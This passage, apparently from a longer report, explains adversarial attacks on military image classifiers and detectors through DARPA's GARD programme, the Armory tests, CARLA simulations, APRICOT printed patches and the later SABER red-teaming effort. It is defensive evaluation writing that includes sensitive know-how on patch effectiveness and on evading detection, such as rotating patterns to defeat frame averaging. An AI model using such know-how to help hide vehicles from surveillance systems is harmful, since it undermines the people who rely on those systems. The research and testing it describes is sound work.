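The pattern also leaves traces a defender can look for. Van Lier and colleagues point out that it adds fine detail that a camera's optics would normally blur. This detail can make losslessly compressed files larger, and it shows up when software separates a picture into coarse and fine components.

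A defender can also detect a fixed pattern by averaging frames, because the pattern stays the same while the scene changes. Suppose a pixel's brightness typically varies by 40 grey levels as the drone moves over the landscape. Averaging 400 sufficiently different frames reduces that variation to about 40/√400, or 2 levels, while a pattern of 8 levels remains at full strength. At one frame every three seconds, this takes 20 minutes. Thermal cameras have fixed flaws of their own, so the defender would have to compare the result with an earlier average from the same camera. An intruder could avoid this check by changing the pattern regularly, but would then need several patterns that all work.

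## How did DARPA's GARD programme try to test realistic attacks?

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early-stage research for the armed forces. In 2019 it launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year programme to develop defences and test them against faint digital changes and physical objects. GARD led to a public test system called Armory, and DARPA also lists APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches, among the programme's products. GARD made physical attacks part of standard testing, but most of its "physical" tests used a simulator, and DARPA deliberately kept military systems out of them.

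### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), had three aims: a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and realistic scenarios for testing those defences. Testing would begin with single sensors, then move to several sensors of one kind, and finally to different kinds of sensors together. An organisation that developed defences could not also build the test system, so that no organisation would evaluate its own defences.

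DARPA (2021) credits five organisations with the programme's public tools. Two Six Technologies built Armory, and MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios. IBM had already created the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences, which the programme extended. Google Research contributed "test dummies", defences with known flaws that researchers could practise finding. The University of Chicago also took part.

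DARPA largely shared the critics' view of norm-bounded attacks. It praised adversarial training because the method is meant to withstand any attack algorithm that stays within a given limit, but noted that it protects only against changes "in a predetermined metric" and that attacks in other metrics still succeed. It considered physical attacks especially important because they bypass defences that only protect data already inside the system. DARPA nonetheless kept the norm-bounded approach, suggesting the defence by Mądry and colleagues as a baseline that new defences should beat.

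GARD's "scenario-based evaluation" gave each test its own threat model, with limits on both attacker and defender. At least one scenario in each phase had to be physical, while the others could be digital or simulated. DARPA also wanted tests of attackers who know little about the target and cannot query it, a case it said researchers had rarely considered.

Several exclusions limit what an army can learn from GARD. DARPA ruled out attacks on military systems, the use of military datasets and ordinary cybersecurity. It also allowed only published attacks, which made the work easier to share openly. A good score therefore shows resistance only to publicly known attacks, while another army that wants to hide its trucks can develop new patterns in secret.

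### Two scores for a defence

DARPA compared four accuracies:

- N is the accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is the accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defence.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The two main scores were:

defence figure of merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement over baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

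The first measure is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores. The second compares the accuracy the defence restores with what the baseline restores. For images, the goals for the two measures were 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the third.

In one of Armory's own tests, a classifier of overhead images had an accuracy of 93% without an attack and 6% under attack. The baseline defence, JPEG compression, raised accuracy under attack to 40%. If a new defence raised it to 70%, it would recover 64 of the 87 percentage points lost to the attack, so the first score would be 0.74. The baseline recovered 34 points, so the second score would be 64/34, or 1.9. To reach the third-phase goal of 3 on the second score, the new defence would need an accuracy of 108%, which is impossible.

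The second score depends heavily on how bad the baseline is. For video, DARPA's final goal was an improvement of 100, which no defence can reach unless the baseline restores at most about 1% of the lost accuracy. If the baseline lowers accuracy further, the score is negative for any defence that raises it. This would have happened in Armory's patch test on the same classifier, where compression lowered accuracy from 23% to 21%. The first score doesn't have this problem, but it still depends on the tester using a strong attack.

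### The parts of an Armory scenario

An Armory scenario combines a dataset, a model, an attack, a defence and a set of metrics. A configuration file names all five, and one command runs the test:

1. Armory loads the data and the model.
2. It runs the model on the unaltered data and records the metrics.
3. An attack, usually from ART, alters the data within the scenario's limits.
4. The model processes the altered data, with or without the defence.
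5. Armory saves the new metrics for comparison.

The software runs in containers, which package it with everything it needs, so results depend less on the computer used. Another researcher can repeat the test from the same file, or replace only the defence and see what changes.

The scenario's description sets out the threat model. In the early edition of Armory's *Scenarios*, for example, the overhead-image classifier works in real time, and a human operator monitors it passively or not at all. The attacker may therefore make any change that isn't obvious at a quick glance. The attack has to be universal because the attacker prepares it in advance, as they would a physical one. Few academic tests are this clear about who is watching. But the description gives no numerical limit on the change, so the tester has to judge what a person would notice.

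The later edition of Armory's *Scenarios* covers many more tasks, including speech recognition and poisoned training data. The image and video scenarios fall into four groups:

| What the attacker changes | Main scenarios |
|---|---|
| The whole picture, faintly | Overhead scenes (RESISC-45), small standard pictures (MNIST and CIFAR-10), human actions in video (UCF101) |
| One region, after capture | Overhead scenes, objects in satellite images (xView), land types in radar and optical images (So2Sat), human actions in video |
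| A panel in a simulated scene | Objects from street level and from overhead (CARLA), pedestrian tracking (CARLA), dynamic APRICOT |
| A printed poster in a photographed scene | APRICOT |

The second group uses patches, so it isn't norm-bounded. It isn't physical either, because no camera photographs the pattern and no real shadows fall on it.

### Results for faint changes and pasted patches

In the video scenario, the attacker made the video and can alter it before handing it over. A small digital change is therefore quite realistic, because the attacker doesn't have to break into a link. The baseline model recognised the action in 92% of 100 clips. One attack that changed pixel values by at most about one grey level reduced this to zero. With video compression as a defence, accuracy under the same attack was 81%, but it fell to 23% when the limit was about four grey levels. An optimised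 patch over 10% of the frame left accuracy at 1% or 2%, with or without compression. These results are direct evidence that compression can remove very faint patterns but is a poor defence against patches.

The faint universal pattern reduced the overhead classifier's accuracy from 93% to 6%. The patch, which could cover up to a quarter of the image, reduced it to 23%. The patch had the harder task of causing a particular wrong label, so these figures don't show that the faint pattern is the stronger attack. Compression was tested as a defence under easy conditions, since the attack was designed against the undefended model.

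So2Sat tested whether a second sensor helps. Its model classifies land from satellite radar and optical images, with 58% accuracy. A patch covering 5% of the image reduced this to zero even when the attacker altered only the radar data or only the optical data, so the second sensor gave the attacker another input to attack. The patch was digital, though, and changing a radar reading with a real object is much harder than overwriting the data.

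In the satellite scenario, the detector's mAP was only 0.28 before any attack. Masked PGD, which is PGD confined to the patch, reduced it to 0.14 with a patch 50 pixels wide and to 0.07 with one 75 pixels wide. At xView's 0.3 metres per pixel, even the smaller patch would be 15 metres wide on the ground, nearly twice the length of a truck in the column. The test therefore measures how the detector reacts to a patch too large for an attacker to carry on a vehicle.

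### Posters in a simulated street

*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack realistic if it passes through the same processing pipeline as the rest of the scene. A pattern pasted onto a finished picture doesn't qualify, because it stays bright even where the pavement around it is in shadow. The team, from Intel and MITRE, describes two better methods using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A program can put a green panel in the simulated scene, measure how the light changes its colour, and correct the pattern to match before inserting it. Alternatively, the simulator can render the pattern as part of the panel, with shadows and reflections.

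Armory's CARLA scenarios use green panels and stored lighting data. The scenario descriptions call the results "physical-like", which is fair if the term isn't taken to mean "physical". They limit the size and shape of the adversarial pattern but don't restrict it to colours that a printer can produce.

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* and later Armory results report several kinds of error separately. The table gives values for undefended colour-image detectors on development data, before and after the attack. Robust DPatch is ART's version of the Lee and Kolter attack, which RAND used in the desert.

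| Scene and attack | mAP | Real objects missed | False objects per image | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, Robust DPatch | 0.76 to 0.68 | 19% to 27% | 4 to 4 | 31 |
| Street, adversarial patch, early settings | 0.76 to 0.54 | 19% to 32% | 4 to 22 | 31 |
| Street, adversarial patch, later settings | 0.78 to 0.01 | 15% to 95% | 6 to 92 | 20 |
| Overhead, Robust DPatch | 0.65 to 0.43 | 29% to 40% | 3 to 17 | 20 |
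| Overhead, adversarial patch | 0.65 to 0.05 | 29% to 80% | 3 to 56 | 20 |

The third row shows that the detector was not robust, although the first row makes it look fairly robust. The later attack took half as many steps as the earlier adversarial patch, but used a different optimiser and a learning rate about 17 times as high. The images and software had also changed somewhat, but mAP without an attack was almost the same. The drop from 0.76 to 0.68 was therefore small mainly because the attack was weak. Anyone who tested a new defence only against Robust DPatch could have been far too confident in it.

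JPEG compression was also a weak defence. It reduced the street detector's mAP from 0.76 to 0.72 without an attack, and from 0.68 to 0.66 under Robust DPatch.

Reporting false objects separately helps show whether a low mAP comes from missed objects or false ones. In one street test with 25 images, Robust DPatch reduced mAP from 0.74 to 0.32. The detector still found 78% of the real objects, compared with 80% before, but the number of false objects rose from about 4 to 30 per image. The patches in RAND's digital tests had the same effect.

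Even the figures for missed objects need careful interpretation. In another test, the detector reported exactly 100 false objects per image and no real ones. That round number suggests the detector can return at most 100 boxes per image. If so, the false boxes may have displaced real ones, and a higher limit might have brought some of them back.

Adding a depth sensor gave partial protection. In one overhead test, the adversarial patch reduced mAP from 0.60 to 0.04 for the colour detector and from 0.58 to 0.19 for a detector that also used depth. The attacker in that test could change the measured depth by only 3 centimetres, which is plausible for a panel with a slightly raised surface. In most of the other depth tests the limit was 3 metres, far more than a flat poster could cause.

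In the tracking scenario, a model follows one pedestrian through a simulated video. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, a patch elsewhere in the scene reduced the average overlap (IoU) between the tracker's box and the pedestrian from 0.55 to 0.14.

A vehicle that misses an object or loses track of it does not necessarily act dangerously. Driving systems combine models with control rules and other software, and Wong, Fung and colleagues (2025) say in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* that it remains unclear whether attacks that fool the models also cause harmful driving. The same uncertainty applies to the drone, because its operator or tracking software may compensate for an error in one frame.

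### What 99% means in dynamic APRICOT

Dynamic APRICOT has over 1,000 images of 15 simulated scenes. Each scene contains green panels of three shapes, seen from three distances, three heights and three angles. The attacker wants the detector to label the panel as a particular everyday object.

"Target success" is the share of cases in which this happens. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, masked PGD succeeded in 99% of cases, with or without JPEG compression. Robust DPatch succeeded in 56% without compression and 61% with it. The evaluation also reports a "target mAP" of 0.91 for masked PGD, which measures how well the detector detects the panels as the chosen objects. A higher target mAP means a more successful attack, unlike mAP in the CARLA tests.

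Masked PGD has an easier task than Robust DPatch because it only looks for a pattern that works in the pictures it is given. Robust DPatch also varies the crop and brightness during the search, so its pattern depends less on exact conditions. The 99% is therefore best read as what an attacker could achieve with full knowledge of the detector and the scene, not as a prediction of how often a printed poster would work. Creating a false object is also a different task from hiding a real one.

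Both attacks are also white-box. Armory can run transfer attacks, and some of its classification scenarios require them, but its main baseline results for detectors don't show how well a pattern would work against a model the attacker has never seen.

Simulation lets researchers change one condition at a time, which physical tests have not allowed. Liu, Singh and colleagues used it to test a defence that removes a patch by masking out the background, and found that the defence worked with a fixed camera but failed when the camera moved slightly. They also found that a patch optimised on a single video of a pedestrian worked poorly elsewhere, while one optimised on ten varied videos generalised better.

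In Two Six Technologies' *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a researcher describes optimising the positions of small duct-tape squares to hide a person from a detector. The design worked in simulation but failed in photographs. The simulated squares always faced the camera and had no shadows, while the real tape followed the curves of the body. Larger cardboard pieces also failed. CARLA simulates shadows and angles much better, so patches designed in it might work more often when printed, but confirming this would require testing printed patches.

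### A thousand photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) provides such a test, using 60 patches designed at MITRE, one round and one square for each combination of ten object categories and three detectors. The categories included apple, cat, person and suitcase. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, all trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. As in the dynamic version, each patch was meant to make the detector report an object that was not there.

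The team used EOT to optimise the patches over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations, then printed them 10 inches (25 centimetres) wide on matte card. In summer 2019, 20 volunteers used mobile phones to take 1,011 photographs of the patches in public places, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. The main advance was the freedom given to the photographers, since earlier physical tests had mostly used fairly controlled settings.

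A patch counted as successful if the detector drew a box on it with a confidence above 0.3. The box needed an IoU of only 0.1 with the patch, because patches often produce many small boxes. The team ignored boxes more than twice the patch's size so that detecting a bench under the patch would not count as a success. For a "targeted" success, the detector also had to label the box with the category the attacker had chosen.

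The next table gives the results for patches tested on the detector they were made for. The middle column is an estimate of how the digital patches would have done if they had the same mix of sizes as the patches in the photographs. It is based on the success rates that Braunegg and colleagues report for small, medium and large patches.

| Detector | Targeted, digital | Targeted, digital, adjusted for size | Targeted, photographed | Any label, photographed |
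|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 9% | 17% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 6% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 8% | 3% | 29% |

Braunegg and colleagues conclude that patches work less well when photographed in the real world. For targeted attacks, however, most of the drop seems to come from the photographed patches being smaller. The digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones generally covered about 2%. After an adjustment for size, the photographed patches did better than the digital ones on Faster R-CNN, equally well on SSD and worse on RetinaNet. The adjustment is rough, since only 64 photographs showed a patch covering 10% or more of the picture. Still, the figures don't support the idea that printing and photographing a patch cut its success by two thirds or more.

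Success rates for any label fell even among small patches, from 80% to 41% on Faster R-CNN. But these rates are hard to interpret because the volunteers photographed only optimised patches, with no plain ones of the same size for comparison. The detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, which suggests that a plain, brightly coloured shape might have fooled them too.

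Patches transferred erratically between detectors. In the photographs, patches made for Faster R-CNN never produced the chosen label on SSD, and did so in 5% of cases on RetinaNet. Patches made for SSD succeeded in 14% of cases on Faster R-CNN, more than twice their rate on SSD itself. A patch might therefore work against a detector the attacker doesn't know, but the attacker could not count on it.

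The patches were also easy to detect. Braunegg and colleagues trained a patch detector on ordinary photographs with artificial patches pasted in, and it found the patches in the test photographs with an average precision (AP) of 0.94. Training on patches of random noise worked equally well, so the detector probably relied on bright colours and strong texture. The team warns that an attacker who knew about the detector could choose colours closer to a natural scene. To help researchers remove patches from pictures, *Segment and Complete* (2021) added the exact outline of every patch to the dataset.

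APRICOT provides little evidence about a drone looking for trucks. It has no thermal images, no views from aircraft and no military targets, and it does not test whether a patch can hide an object. Only about 15 photographs show a patch from a severe angle. The patches also fill far more of the picture than anything the column could carry. A patch that covers 2% of a 12-megapixel photograph is about 490 pixels wide before the detector shrinks the picture. The two-metre roof decal considered earlier fills 70 of the 327,680 pixels in the drone's frame, or 0.02%.

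### What became of the tools

GARD was most useful for making tests exactly repeatable. Two teams that disagree about a defence can run it on the same images with the same attack and see which of them is right. The weak Robust DPatch result was also much easier to correct because Armory's published results included the settings and the separate error counts. But a shared baseline can make a weak attack seem like a credible test, and because the programme used civilian data, later work would have to establish its military value.

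DARPA transferred some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads AI tools through the armed forces. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said in March 2024 that the office could adapt them to military needs. He also said that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against both noise and physical attacks, but gave no figures to show how close they came to GARD's 2019 goals. One of his examples was a sticker that makes a model label a tank as a school bus, but none of Armory's public scenarios tests a pattern on a military vehicle.

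The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, as the programme was ending. Two Six Technologies stopped developing the original Armory code and planned to archive it in 2024. The company replaced it with *Armory-library*, a smaller library that users can build into their own tests. DARPA and a US Army contract paid for the work. The library's introductory example still uses PGD, the standard norm-bounded attack, against a classifier of food photographs.

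### SABER and tests on real vehicles

In March 2025 DARPA announced a programme much closer to the military problem, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA acknowledged in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data. SABER is meant to create a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, the team will assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the armed forces could field within one to three years.

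DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes two planned targets. One is an off-road ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The other is a drone that has both colour and thermal cameras, like the drone watching the truck column. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors.

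SABER also drops two of GARD's restrictions by testing military systems and welcoming specialists in ordinary cyberattacks. DARPA plans to vary how much the red team knows about the target from test to test. This could show how much an attack's success depends on white-box access, which Armory's detector baselines don't show. The planned attacks include physically constrained patches, poisoned training data and model theft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

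The latest public news of the programme is from February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that BAE Systems, a defence company, had won a $3.9 million SABER contract to develop attack techniques and tools for assessing battlefield systems. As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have released any results from tests on the drone or the ground vehicle.
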